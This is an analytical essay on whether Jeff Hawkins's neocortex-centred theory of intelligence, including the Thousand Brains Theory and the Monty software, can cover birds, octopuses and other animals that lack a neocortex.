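# Can a theory of intelligence based on the neocortex be general?

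## The neocortex and the objection that a theory of it is too narrow

The neocortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain, mostly six layers deep. In humans it makes up about nine tenths of the cerebral cortex, and neuroscientists link it with perception, reasoning and language. Some theorists explain intelligence itself by what the neocortex does. The most prominent is Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the research company Numenta, who holds that the neocortex consists of many near-identical units, each of which learns a predictive model of its input.

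Only mammals have a neocortex, but other animals also solve hard problems. Crows use tools, for example, and octopuses unscrew jars. A theory that equates intelligence with the work of the neocortex must either deny that these animals are intelligent or cover only part of its subject. Neuroanatomists of the early twentieth century mostly denied that birds were intelligent. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), they saw no layers in the bird brain and inferred that much of bird behaviour was reflex. Biologists now rate the intelligence of birds far more highly, which strengthens the objection that a neocortical theory is too narrow.

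### Layers, columns and the pallium

The neocortex is two to four millimetres thick. Its layers lie parallel to the surface and differ in their cells and connections. Usually, signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, arrive at layer four, and large cells in layer five send output back to the thalamus and to older structures below the cortex. The definition includes the word "mostly" because whales and dolphins lack layer four, as Werbos and Wack (2026) point out in *Beyond scaling*.

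Nerve fibres also run at right angles to the layers and join their cells into small vertical circuits called cortical columns, while other fibres link each column sideways to its neighbours. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, describe this arrangement as rather uniform across most of the cortex. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all columns run the same algorithm, and that the neocortex could expand quickly in evolution because it only needed more copies of the column. Hawkins retells the proposal in Numenta's *Episode 12*, a podcast conversation on defining intelligence, and puts the human count at 100,000 or 200,000 columns. The proposal appeals to theorists because, if Mountcastle was right, explaining one column would explain most of the neocortex.

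Every vertebrate has a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals it is mostly neocortex, but it also includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. In one widely used scheme, the pallium has four divisions, and the neocortex develops from the dorsal (topmost) one. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues, 2026) describes what the dorsal division becomes in other animals.

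| Animals | Arrangement of the pallium | What the dorsal division becomes | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Layers, mostly six in the neocortex | Neocortex | Yes |
| Reptiles | Layers, typically three | Dorsal cortex | No |
| Birds | Mostly clusters of cells | Wulst, or hyperpallium | No |
| Amphibians and fish | Simpler arrangements | Disputed in bony fish | No |
| Octopuses, insects | No pallium | None | No |

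Anatomists do not agree on which part of a bird's brain to compare with the neocortex, because rival schemes count six divisions or treat the bird pallium as one continuous gradient. The comparison is even harder for bony fish, because the walls of their forebrain fold outward during development, while those of land vertebrates fold inward, and this probably changes how the regions are arranged. According to *Sensory maps in the telencephalic pallium of goldfish*, whether such fish have any region comparable to neocortex "remains highly controversial".

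The entry for birds also needs a qualification. Imaging with polarised light, which shows the direction of individual nerve fibres, has revealed layers and columns in the sensory areas of the bird pallium. But Maldarelli and Güntürkün stress that this structure is limited to the sensory areas. The nidopallium caudolaterale, which does for birds roughly what the prefrontal cortex does for mammals, is a cluster without layers or columns. They suggest that layers suit sensory work because sensory input arrives as a map, such as the image on the retina, and a stack of layers can analyse each point for several features while keeping the map intact. They are concerned with consciousness, but the anatomy matters just as much for intelligence, because the bird area most like the mammalian seat of planning lacks the layers and columns that make the sensory areas resemble neocortex.

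### How distant the relatives are

Mammals, reptiles and birds are amniotes, animals whose embryos develop inside a membrane that keeps eggs from drying out on land. The mammal line split from the line leading to reptiles and birds about 320 million years ago. Fossil claw prints from Australia may push that date back, if their discoverers have interpreted them correctly. The prints are about 355 million years old, while the oldest amniote fossils known before them were about 319 million years old, according to Scientific American's *Newly Discovered Fossil Tracks May Rewrite Early History of Reptiles*. Birds are a branch of the reptile line, closer to crocodiles and turtles than to lizards.

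The split between vertebrates and molluscs is far older, and its date is in dispute. Both belong to the Bilateria, the group of animals with a left and a right side, so they cannot have split before that group arose. Researchers date the group's origin with molecular clocks, which convert genetic differences into time using rocks of known age. The upper limit on the date comes from rocks that should have preserved animals but contain none, and the choice of rock makes a large difference. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, arrive at central estimates between 667 and 692 million years ago. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* uses younger limits and gives a range of 582 to 569 million. Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan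 diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran*, compare several timescales, the youngest of which puts the group's origin at 545 million. Even that date is roughly 200 million years before the split between birds and mammals.

These evolutionary distances limit how a similarity between two animals could have arisen. Biologists call a similarity a homology if both animals inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent evolution if it evolved separately in each lineage. Crows and chimpanzees both inherited a pallium, so a circuit their brains share could be either. Octopuses have neurons but no pallium. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that octopuses evolved intelligence "in a way that's completely independent". Octopuses therefore provide a clearer test of a theory about vertebrate circuits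 than crows do.

### What "general" can mean

A good deal of the quarrel over Hawkins comes from a slide between different meanings of "general".

A theory is general in scope if it covers every intelligent system. The physics of lift is a theory of flight with wide scope, since it applies to falcons and aeroplanes alike; a theory of feathers is not. A theory is general in ability if it explains everything that the systems it covers can do. Hawkins makes a claim of this kind when he argues that people learn Portuguese, guitar and mathematics with the same basic algorithm. That could be true of every human being and tell us nothing about crows. (He sets a limit himself: he places emotion in older parts of the brain and leaves it out of his definition of intelligence.)

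Finally, a theory is general as a design if it would suffice to build a machine able to learn almost anything. Hawkins's model here is the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough memory and time. He told Numenta's podcast host that a mouse and a human resemble a tiny computer and a large one, in that they work on the same principle but differ in capacity and in what they have learned. He also gave the example of his old toaster, which monitored the toast with mechanical parts and had no computer inside. Hawkins doesn't draw this conclusion, but the example shows that a theory can be general as a design and narrow in scope. The theory of universal computation guides an engineer who wants to build a machine that can run any program, but it explains nothing about the mechanical toaster.

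The objection that crows and octopuses reason without a neocortex directly concerns the theory's scope. One such animal is enough to show that a theory of the neocortex does not cover every reasoner. It does not affect generality in ability, which concerns only the systems the theory covers. On design, it suggests only that other designs exist.

Hawkins could answer that a crow has a set of clever mechanisms for particular jobs and is not a general learner. That answer is coherent, but it depends on a factual claim about crows that is not obviously true. The comparisons collected in *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* put crows and parrots, whose brains weigh 1 to 25 grams, on a par with great apes.

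### Necessary, sufficient, and at which level

A neocortex is sufficient for intelligence if everything with a working one is intelligent, and necessary if nothing without one is intelligent. Neither claim implies the other. Hawkins's engineering programme depends only on something like sufficiency, namely that a machine built on the principles of the neocortex should be intelligent. Clever birds, which have no neocortex, are evidence against necessity but not against sufficiency.

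The claim that the neocortex is sufficient for intelligence also has critics. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026), a viewpoint article against "corticocentric bias" in neuroscience, argues that the cortex controls behaviour only indirectly, through connections from layer five to motor centres that are much older in evolution. On that account, a neocortex by itself would do nothing. Hawkins can partly answer this objection because he defines intelligence by the quality of an internal model, not by behaviour. But he also holds that the neocortex learns its model through movement, so it needs something that can produce movement. The neocortex can therefore be sufficient only when combined with the rest of a mammalian brain, or with some substitute for it.

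Hawkins maintains that nothing can be "generally smart" without a general-purpose reference frame, a coordinate system that records where the parts of an object lie, but he does not claim that a neocortex is necessary. In his theory, a column of the neocortex stores knowledge in a reference frame, and he grants that older parts of the brain also contain maps of this sort and that different animals build their maps in different ways. A crow's lack of a neocortex therefore does not refute his claim, though evidence that a crow learned widely without any reference frames would.

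The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level is the system's function or goal, such as memory or planning. The algorithmic level is the abstract operations that achieve it, such as predictive coding, in which the brain compares its predictions with its input and passes on the errors. These examples come from Bennett's *The Evolution of Human Intelligence* (2024). The implementation level is the physical machinery. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil compute the same sum with different algorithms and different hardware, so a theory of the calculator's chip would not apply to the child, but a theory of addition would.

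Hawkins's theory makes claims at the levels of hardware, algorithms and computation. The hardware claim concerns six-layered columns and is not general, because crows are intelligent without such columns. The algorithmic claim concerns reference frames, and anatomy cannot settle whether a crow's clustered neurons use them. The computational claim concerns learning a model of the world and predicting with it, which crows very probably do.

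If we defended the theory only at the top level, where intelligence is just modelling the world, we would have to count bacteria as intelligent. Hawkins allows that even a bacterium that turns along a chemical gradient has a model of the world, written in its genes. He excludes bacteria by requiring a general-purpose method of learning, which is a requirement about the algorithm. We could learn the most from comparing the neocortex with the brains of other animals at that level.

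### How readers and reviewers have put the objection

Versions of all this have come up on Numenta's own public forum. The posts are informal and prove nothing about brains, but several go to the right place. In the thread *Shared brain structure among different intelligent species*, a reader who had just finished Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* argued that the theory would be false if there were "an intelligent brain on earth that lacks these cortical columns", and proposed crows, parrots and octopuses as candidates. The same reader had found hints of columns in all three and did not feel able to judge them. (For birds the hint was a fair one, within the limits of the sensory areas.)

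One reply was that columns are "just the mammal way" and that any repeating unit will do. This avoids the objection by giving up the theory's most specific claim. Many tissues, including the liver, consist of repeating units, so a defender must then specify what a unit has to compute. The theory's evidence about columns no longer helps with that.

In *How are birds so intelligent without a neocortext?*, some participants attributed bird intelligence to convergent evolution. Others favoured the view that birds and mammals inherited a basic circuit from a common ancestor more than 300 million years ago and later adapted it separately. The second view would help Hawkins's theory, which would then describe a circuit shared by many vertebrates, even though it names only the mammalian version. But one participant recalled from a textbook that the common ancestor probably had only allocortex, the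 simpler kind of cortex that surrounds the neocortex in mammals. If so, the changes that turned allocortex into neocortex came later, and birds cannot have inherited them.

A contributor to a third thread, *Cognition without Cortex*, asked what Numenta would have done differently had it started from the bird brain. The contributor reasoned that since the bird brain and the neocortex achieve much the same, the details of local circuitry may matter less than the connections between processing units. This argument applies Marr's distinction, and it suggests a sensible research proposal, which is to compare two brains that differ in structure but have similar abilities and treat what they share as more likely to be essential.

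Rafael Harth's *Book Review* (2020), which assesses Hawkins's earlier book *On Intelligence* (2004, with Sandra Blakeslee), disputes the claim that nobody can build artificial intelligence without understanding the brain. By Harth's account, Hawkins argues that one must first understand intelligence, and that one cannot understand intelligence without the brain. Harth replies that this argument works only if one already believes that intelligence is "inherently tied to the neocortex". He would accept "human intelligence = prediction" sooner than "intelligence = prediction", and complains that Hawkins sees no difference between them. Hawkins does raise the obvious counterexample, that engineers built aircraft unlike any falcon, but, according to Harth, answers it with little more than a statement of disagreement and a philosophical thought experiment.

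Harth questions whether the neocortex is necessary for intelligence in machines, whereas the forum questioned whether it is necessary in animals. Harth does not dispute the account of the neocortex itself. Harth saw no comparable red flags in the rest of the book and accepts that studying the brain might even be the best route to artificial intelligence, but denies that Hawkins has shown it to be the only one.

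The habit of treating mammals as the whole field has continued since these exchanges. Werbos and Wack propose four levels of "vertebrate intelligence", all named after mammals: rodent, primate, human and cetacean. But they state that they rank brain architectures and "decline to rank cognition", and in a late paragraph they grant that birds achieve complex cognition without a neocortex and leave open whether birds fit the scheme.

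Still, Werbos and Wack's examples of bird cognition are hard to reconcile with their levels. They hold that an animal at the rodent level learns only from its own experience, and that learning from others arrives with the primate level and its mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. But one of their examples is crows that pass on knowledge of a threat to group members that didn't know about it. If those crows learn from one another, they do at least part of what the primate level was supposed to add, without the six-layered cortex that defines the rodent level.

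## Hawkins's theory: intelligence as prediction by cortical columns

Hawkins starts from the observation that the tissue of the neocortex looks much the same throughout, even though it supports sight, hearing, speech and the control of movement. He takes this uniformity as the main clue to what intelligence is.

### One circuit for many jobs

Mountcastle proposed a shared algorithm in a 1978 paper, "An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function". Anatomists already knew that the neocortex looks uniform but, as Hawkins and Blakeslee recount in *On Intelligence*, they focused on the differences between regions. Regions vary in thickness, cell density and the length of their sideways connections, and the primary visual area has extra divisions in one layer. Mountcastle tried to explain the similarity, and concluded that a region's job depends on its connections. One region handles vision because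 it receives signals from the eyes, and another controls muscles because its output goes to the spinal cord. He thought that connections also explained the small anatomical differences.

The shared operation need not be simple. In a talk at MIT, *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, Hawkins (2017) counted at least twelve populations of excitatory cells in a column, along with two input routes, two output routes and a roughly equally complex network of inhibitory cells. He acknowledged that the arrangement varies but called it "remarkably consistent". Researchers outside his company describe the anatomy similarly. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (Bennett, 2020) proposes a different account of what the circuit does, but also takes the neocortex to consist of repeating subunits "largely identical in circuitry".

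Circuits that look alike could still do different things, so Hawkins and Blakeslee turn to cases where a region receives unusual input. Surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally handles hearing, and the animals developed working visual pathways there. In newborn rats, experimenters moved pieces of visual cortex into the region for touch, and the transplanted tissue came to process touch. People blind from birth use the rearmost part of the cortex, which normally processes vision, to read braille. Paul Bach-y-Rita, a biomedical engineer, built a device that turns a camera image into points of pressure on the tongue. Erik Weihenmayer, a mountaineer who went blind at thirteen, used it to notice a ball rolling towards him and reach for a drink.

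Hawkins and Blakeslee also argue from skills that our distant ancestors lacked. Literate adults have an area of visual cortex that seems devoted to letters and digits, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have built it, so experience must have shaped it. The same brain could have learned any of thousands of languages, or chess, or theoretical physics. Their last argument is that Mountcastle's proposal would explain how the human neocortex expanded so fast. It grew dramatically only a couple of million years ago, and it kept the same thickness and very nearly the same structure as in other mammals.

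The surgical experiments are the best of this evidence, because the experimenters changed a region's input and its function changed too. They show that patches of neocortex can do one another's jobs to some degree, but not what operation the patches share. The letter area is weaker evidence, because a region that evolved to recognise small shapes could learn letters without being able to learn arbitrary tasks. The argument from speed is an inference about which changes evolve easily, and Hawkins and Blakeslee qualify it themselves. They add that the human motor cortex has many more connections to the muscles than that of other mammals, so damage there paralyses a person but may leave a rat with no noticeable deficit. By their own account, human abilities depend on new wiring as well as more columns.

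All this evidence comes from mammals. It gives good reason to think that one kind of circuit underlies most of what a mammal can learn, but it is irrelevant to what crows do, because they lack that circuit.

### Prediction from memory

Hawkins and Blakeslee propose that every region of the neocortex performs the same operation, prediction. They call their account the memory-prediction framework.

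Hawkins introduces the idea that the cortex makes predictions with a thought experiment. While you are out, someone alters your front door, perhaps by moving the knob an inch or replacing a hollow door with solid oak. When you come home, you notice within a couple of seconds. You probably didn't check the door against a list of its properties, because the list would be endless and neurons are too slow to search it. So, he argues, your cortex must already have been predicting the position of the knob and the weight of the door.

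In Hawkins's theory, prediction means that the neurons that respond to a sensation become active before it arrives. The cortex then compares this prediction with the actual input, and people notice only when the two differ. After New York stopped running its elevated trains, for example, people called the police at night to report that something had woken them. They tended to call around the times the trains used to pass.

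Hawkins and Blakeslee define intelligence by this capacity and measure it by how well a brain remembers and predicts patterns in the world, including language, mathematics, the properties of objects and social situations. Hawkins reached the idea in 1986 when he noticed that he understood the contents of his office without doing anything about them. The book concludes that "Prediction, not behavior, is the proof of intelligence". That conclusion challenges Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by how they converse.

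The book argues that the predictions come from memory, based on what it calls the one hundred-step rule. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to collect its inputs, fire and reset. A person can tell in half a second whether a photograph contains a cat, so the signal can pass through a chain of at most a hundred neurons. A conventional computer of the time needed billions of steps for the same task, and the book concludes that the brain looks up the answer instead of computing it. The rule limits the length of the chain, but each step can involve millions of neurons at once. A hundred such steps leave room for a great deal of computation, so the rule doesn't establish that the brain works by retrieval.

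The framework itself is easiest to follow with a tune that the listener knows, played in an unfamiliar key.

- The cortex stores the tune as a sequence, in which each element calls up the next. Hawkins and Blakeslee think all memories have this form, which is why hardly anyone can recite the alphabet backwards.
- A few notes are enough to recall the rest. The authors call such a memory auto-associative, meaning that part of a pattern retrieves the whole, as when a child's shoes below a curtain bring to mind the child behind it.
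- What the cortex stores is the intervals between notes and not the notes themselves, so the memory works in any key. The book calls this an invariant representation.
- To predict a particular note, the cortex combines the stored interval with the last note heard. If the last note was C and the next interval is a rising major third, it expects E.
- The next note arrives. If it is not E, the listener notices a mistake.

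The regions of the neocortex form a hierarchy, which Hawkins and Blakeslee use to explain how stable memories arise from unstable input. The eyes jump about three times a second. In the primary visual area, where each cell responds to a tiny part of the scene, activity changes with every jump. Several stages higher, in a region called IT, some cells stay active as long as a face is anywhere in view. Sensory signals travel up this hierarchy, and expectations travel down through at least as many connections. Most earlier models ignored the downward connections, and the framework has the merit of assigning them a function.

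The theory also has to account for action, because what an animal senses next depends on what it does. Hawkins and Blakeslee propose that when a person raises an arm, the cortex first predicts the sight of the raised arm, and this prediction triggers the motor commands that raise it.

Hawkins's group later suggested how single neurons might represent predictions, and he summarised the proposal in the MIT talk. A pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the neocortex, has between 5,000 and 30,000 excitatory synapses, the contacts through which other neurons excite it. Fewer than a tenth of these can make it fire. But when about fifteen of the others are active close together on one branch, they raise the cell's voltage for a while without making it fire. Hawkins treats this primed state as the prediction. If the expected input then arrives, the primed cell fires slightly before its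 neighbours and inhibits them, so only a few cells respond. If no cell is primed, the whole group responds, and this larger burst signals that the input was unexpected.

Priming lets a network use context. Hawkins's example is a network trained on the sequences ABCD and XBCY. After A, B and C it primes the cells for D, and after X, B and C it primes the cells for Y, although the last two inputs are the same in both cases. After B and C alone it primes both sets of cells.

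### Recognising a cup by touch

A tune's notes arrive in a fixed order, so the notes already heard are enough to predict the next one. Touch is harder to predict because the next sensation depends on where the finger moves. Hawkins considered this while touching a coffee cup. He knew what his finger would feel if he moved it to the rim or to the rough base. To predict this, his cortex had to represent both which object he was holding and where on it the finger would land. The finger's position relative to his body would not help, because the cup might be anywhere. Some part of the cortex must therefore represent locations in a reference frame relative to the cup. Hawkins calls this a "deduced requirement", which he reached by reasoning about the task rather than by recording from neurons.

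Grid cells, in an older region of the brain called the entorhinal cortex, represent an animal's location in a room and update it as the animal moves, even in the dark. In *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) propose that every cortical column contains similar cells. In this proposal, which is the core of the Thousand Brains Theory, the cells track a fingertip's location on a cup as a rat's grid cells track the rat's location in a room.

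In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025, revised August 2026), Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay give particular layers of the column different roles. Cells in upper layer six represent the sensor's location on the object, which they update using movement signals. The sensed feature arrives in layer four, where the column links it to that location. Cells in layer three represent the whole object, and their activity stays constant as the sensor moves over it. The column therefore remembers an object as a set of features at locations, much like an engineer's computer-aided design file.

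Suppose, then, that a column receives input from one fingertip and has learned a coffee cup, a drinks can and a tennis ball. The talk follows the recognition through three touches:

1. The finger meets a surface that all three objects could have, and the cells for cup, can and ball all become active.
2. The finger moves, the location updates, and the finger meets a lip. A ball has no lip, so the cells for the ball fall silent.
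3. At another location the finger meets a feature that is wrong for the can. Only the cells for the cup remain active.

For this to work, one layer of cells must hold several candidates at once without mixing them up. Hawkins explains how this is possible using a layer of 5,000 neurons, in which each candidate is a pattern of 100 active cells, or 2 per cent. There are about 3 × 10²¹¹ possible patterns, and two random ones share only two cells on average. Ten patterns together activate up to a thousand cells, a fifth of the layer. If a neuron has synapses from twenty cells of one particular pattern, the probability that all twenty are active by chance is then 0.2²⁰, about one in a hundred trillion. The column can therefore keep ten candidates active and still tell them apart. Fewer cells stay active as candidates drop out, so the amount of activity also shows the uncertainty that remains.

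A person touching the cup with three fingers can recognize it in one grasp. The input to one column might fit a cup or a ball, while the input to another fits a cup or a can. Cells that represent objects have long connections to their counterparts in other columns, which let the columns settle on the one object that fits all their input. Hawkins calls this process voting. It also works between senses, since columns for sight and for touch each hold their own model of the cup. The name "Thousand Brains Theory" refers to these many parallel models. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) therefore classes the columns as a form of collective intelligence, a distributed system of repeated modules.

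In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure*, Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) built a network of this kind. The talk describes a test of it on digital models of about eighty everyday objects. The network had 4,096 neurons in each layer of each column and controlled a virtual hand. Using a single finger, it could seldom identify an object from one touch, but it was mostly right after six touches, and ten were enough. With more columns, it needed fewer touches, and eventually only one. These results show that the mechanism works as described when a programmer supplies the location signal. At that stage the group had only a hypothesis about where real columns would get one.

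The biological evidence for that signal is still limited. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, review reports of grid-like activity in rodents, bats and humans. They are sympathetic to the idea that it occurs throughout the brain, but write that its functions outside the hippocampal region "remain elusive". *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning*, which builds on Hawkins's proposal, calls the topic "unsettled". In 2017 Hawkins placed the sensor's orientation in the upper part of layer six and its location in the lower part, but the current version of the theory reverses them. A theory can survive such changes, but they suggest that the reasoning about cups and fingers supports this one more firmly than the anatomy does.

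### Cups with logos, and abstract ideas

Most objects consist of other objects. When a mug carries a familiar logo, people learn the combination in a few glances without relearning the logo. Hawkins and colleagues first supposed that the cortex stores the logo's position, size and angle on the mug. They gave this up because a logo can also bend in the middle or grow larger towards one end, and people learn these variants just as easily. They now propose that two columns at different levels of the hierarchy process input from the same spot, with one representing the logo and the other the mug. At each spot, connections between the columns link a location on the logo to a location on the mug, so the cortex can store any bend or stretch point by point.

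This changes the role of the hierarchy. In the Thousand Brains Theory, regions at every level represent whole objects, and the hierarchy records which objects are parts of others. In the usual account, which the 2004 book largely shared, lower regions detect edges and only higher ones represent whole objects.

The two columns must also allow for tilt. Someone who leans over can still read a page, although the image has turned on the retina. Hawkins and colleagues propose that the thalamus rotates the signals to match the stored model before they enter the cortex. As support, they cite Sauvan and Peterhans (1999), who tilted rhesus monkeys in a chair and found cells in the primary visual area that responded to an edge the same way whatever the animal's tilt. Some cells in that area respond to an edge only at a certain place on a known object, and Hawkins and colleagues predict that such a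 cell will keep firing when the object rotates. Franken and Reynolds (2021) found some evidence of this, but they used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn.

To be general in ability, the theory must also explain abstract thought. Hawkins suggested in 2017 that thinking about mathematics or politics might use the same mechanism, with ideas as locations and mental operations as movements. A mathematical transformation would take the thinker from one expression to another, as a step takes a rat across a room. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* extends this to language, in which a sensor would move through a sentence. The suggestion follows naturally from Mountcastle's proposal, since if all columns do the same thing, the columns involved in algebra work the same way as the columns involved in touch. But that proposal is its only support, and no simulation has yet shown columns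 of this type learning algebra.

### Monty

The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta and is now a non-profit organisation, implements the theory in software called Monty, after Mountcastle. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins describe its design in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024). Each learning module plays the role of a cortical column and receives input from one small sensor patch, so no part of the system has the whole image. Each module can build a model of a complete object, propose movements and exchange votes with other modules. But Monty has no layers and doesn't simulate firing neurons. It stores an object as a set of points in three-dimensional space, because its designers are willing to depart from biology wherever engineering offers something better.

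Monty recognises an object by keeping score. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, gives the rule. A module holds many hypotheses, each of which combines an object, an orientation and a location of the sensor on that object. When the sensor moves, each hypothesis implies a new location, and the module looks up what it has stored there. It then updates the evidence:

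new evidence = a × old evidence + b × (match of features + match of orientation)

Here a and b are fixed weights. If both are 1 and the hypotheses "upright cup" and "upright can" each have a score of 2, a touch that scores +1 for the cup and −1 for the can moves them to 3 and 1. When another module votes, Monty corrects the vote for the distance between the two sensors and raises the scores of the hypotheses that match it. Monty deletes hypotheses that stop gaining evidence. When even the best hypothesis stops gaining evidence, which is the software's counterpart to surprise, Monty generates new ones.

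*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reported the first quantitative tests of Monty. The system had to name household objects and work out their orientations, using the same standard set that supplied the objects for the 2017 simulation. It recognised objects in orientations it had not encountered in training and coped with noisy input. It classified objects mainly by overall shape, whereas image-recognition networks tend to rely on texture, and it detected symmetries without being instructed to look for them. It also used its own models to choose movements, moving to where its leading hypotheses differed most, and it recognised objects faster when several modules voted. It retained old objects as it learned new ones, whereas conventional neural networks tend to overwrite earlier learning when their training data arrive in sequence.

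These are real strengths, and they are the ones the theory leads one to expect. The task is still a small part of what a neocortex does, and Leadholm and colleagues call the system's development "nascent". Clay and colleagues want Monty eventually to solve "any task the neocortex can solve", and list language, abstract concepts and the modelling of other minds among the abilities they design for. (They would leave the multiplication of huge numbers and the prediction of protein structures to other technologies.)

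Progress since then has been steady and mostly technical. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a review of the first quarter, reports 197 accepted code changes, a working prototype with a standard physics simulator and better modelling of composite objects. But in their August revision, Hawkins and colleagues still say that some of the theory's ideas, particularly those about composite objects, "have not yet been tested in computational models".

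Goria, working outside the project, extended Monty to objects in motion. Earlier theories of reference frames, Goria points out, had dealt only with objects at rest, so a module could not tell a full bottle from an empty one. Goria's version also scores each hypothesis by how well it explains an object's motion. The test used four simulated boxes that looked identical but had different weights hidden inside. The system could identify a box after watching it fly for 0.9 seconds on each of a few throws, and did so more reliably than a version that ran the same physics in a separate module. In another experiment, it discovered from their motion that identical-looking boxes were different objects. But Goria built the laws of motion into the system, so it had to learn only how each box's mass was distributed.

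Monty is relevant to the theory's scope because it recognises cups using reference frames, movement and voting, without neurons or the neocortex's six layers. If it counts as a success for the theory, it is a success for the algorithm and direct evidence that the algorithm can run without a neocortex. It is a separate question whether real columns, or any animals without a neocortex, run something like it.

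### Lizards, dolphins and trees

Hawkins and Blakeslee discuss other animals in two places, and the two passages pull in different directions.

In the evolutionary account they give in chapter 5, reptiles had keen senses and complex but fairly rigid behaviour. Evolution then attached a memory system, the neocortex, to the sensory pathway, which let the animal use its old behaviours more intelligently. In their example, a rat on its second visit to a maze recognises a corner, recalls the cheese that lay beyond it and turns the right way. A lizard, they write, has a much poorer memory and "may have to search a maze anew every time".

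They cite no experiment for this, although testing lizards in a maze could check it. They also start from a "reptilian brain with no cortex", but living reptiles do have a cortex, though one with fewer layers than the neocortex. The claim also fits badly with Hawkins's later theory. In the 2017 talk he argued that evolution must have found a way to map surroundings long ago, because all animals move and need to find their way home. He also endorsed a proposal that the neocortex arose when two parts of an older, three-layered structure folded together. If columns reuse ancient machinery for navigation, lizards should have inherited some of it, and it should help them in a maze.

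The same chapter says that dolphins have a large cortex with only three layers. Hawkins withdrew this claim in *Non-human neocortex, sensory-motor inference*, on Numenta's forum, after Minou asked about the missing layer four in whales and dolphins. "That is not true," he wrote, adding that the dolphin neocortex is currently thought to be the same as that of other mammals. The correction means the theory covers dolphins again, but it may overstate their similarity to other mammals. According to the theory, layer four is where a column joins a feature to its location. If dolphins lack that layer, another must perform this task, and the theory's assignment of tasks to layers cannot be essential even among mammals.

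In chapter 7, Hawkins and Blakeslee take a much wider view of intelligence when they ask whether animals are intelligent. They describe a single-celled pond creature that swims towards higher concentrations of food. They say the cell predicts that it will find more food that way, and that the memory behind the prediction is in its DNA. A tree likewise predicts where it will find water and light when it grows its roots down and its branches up. They say the cell is not intelligent in the everyday sense but is by a "more academic measure", at the far end of a continuum that includes all living things.

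They then divide the history of intelligence into three epochs, according to where memories lie and how they pass from one creature to another.

| Epoch | Where the memory lies | When it can change | How it reaches others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | Genes | Over generations | Inheritance |
| Modifiable nervous systems | Connections between neurons | Within a lifetime | Direct observation only |
| Language (humans only) | Brains, speech and writing | Within a lifetime | Telling and teaching |

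Hawkins and Blakeslee define the second epoch of intelligence by the arrival of connections that experience could alter, which they credit with a burst of new species "from fish to snails to humans". So Hawkins, the best-known advocate of the neocortex, placed snails in the same epoch as rats. He and Blakeslee write that the creation and growth of the neocortex "occurred within this second epoch, but did not define it".

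### A broad theory and a narrow one

The book therefore contains two theories. The broad one is that intelligence is the use of memory to predict, and that all living things have it to different degrees. The narrow one is that mammals make these predictions with a sheet of near-identical columns. The Thousand Brains Theory is a later and much more detailed version of the narrow one.

Evidence that intelligence is prediction does little to show that cortical columns produce it, and vice versa. Experiments on rewired ferrets support the claim about columns but leave open whether a snail predicts anything. A bee that learned to anticipate food would fit the broad theory but would be no reason to believe the claim about columns. Readers can easily miss this because Hawkins and Blakeslee use the word "intelligence" for both. If someone objects that octopuses are clever, a defender can reply that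 the theory is about prediction and covers them. But if asked how prediction works, the defender would have to describe columns, which octopuses do not have. Each reply is fair on its own, but nobody has shown that a single theory supports both.

The narrow theory can be tested. Experiments could show that columns have no cells for location, or that the thalamus does not rotate its signals. But no organism could be a counterexample to the broad theory, at least in the form that includes trees. We can say that a tree predicts water below ground, but this adds nothing to saying that trees whose roots grew downwards left more offspring. By the same reasoning, a polar bear's fur predicts cold. Any inherited trait that helps its owner would count as a prediction, which makes "prediction" another name for adaptation.

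It also departs from the book's own use of "prediction". In the example of the altered door, prediction meant activity that comes before a sensation and is then compared with it. The description of the tree includes no such comparison. If the soil below is dry, the tree may die, but no part of it has registered a mismatch.

Still, the broad theory does make a claim about the world. The epochs imply that creatures whose memory lies only in their genes will fail when their surroundings change suddenly, while those with modifiable nervous systems can adjust within a lifetime. This would be wrong if single cells could learn, which Hawkins and Blakeslee assumed they could not. But the claim rests on the distinction between inheriting and learning, and very little on the concept of prediction.

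A more useful definition lies between the two. It would count as intelligent only organisms that learn during their lives what to expect and respond when the expectation fails. This excludes fur and roots, and it doesn't mention a neocortex. Experimenters could test a lizard or a bee by training it to expect an event, leaving the event out, and watching for a reaction like that of the New Yorkers who noticed when their trains didn't come. Hawkins has moved some way in this direction since the book, because the general-purpose learning he now requires would exclude the book's single-celled swimmer. He also requires reference frames, a stricter condition that is, so far, much harder to test in an animal without cortical columns.

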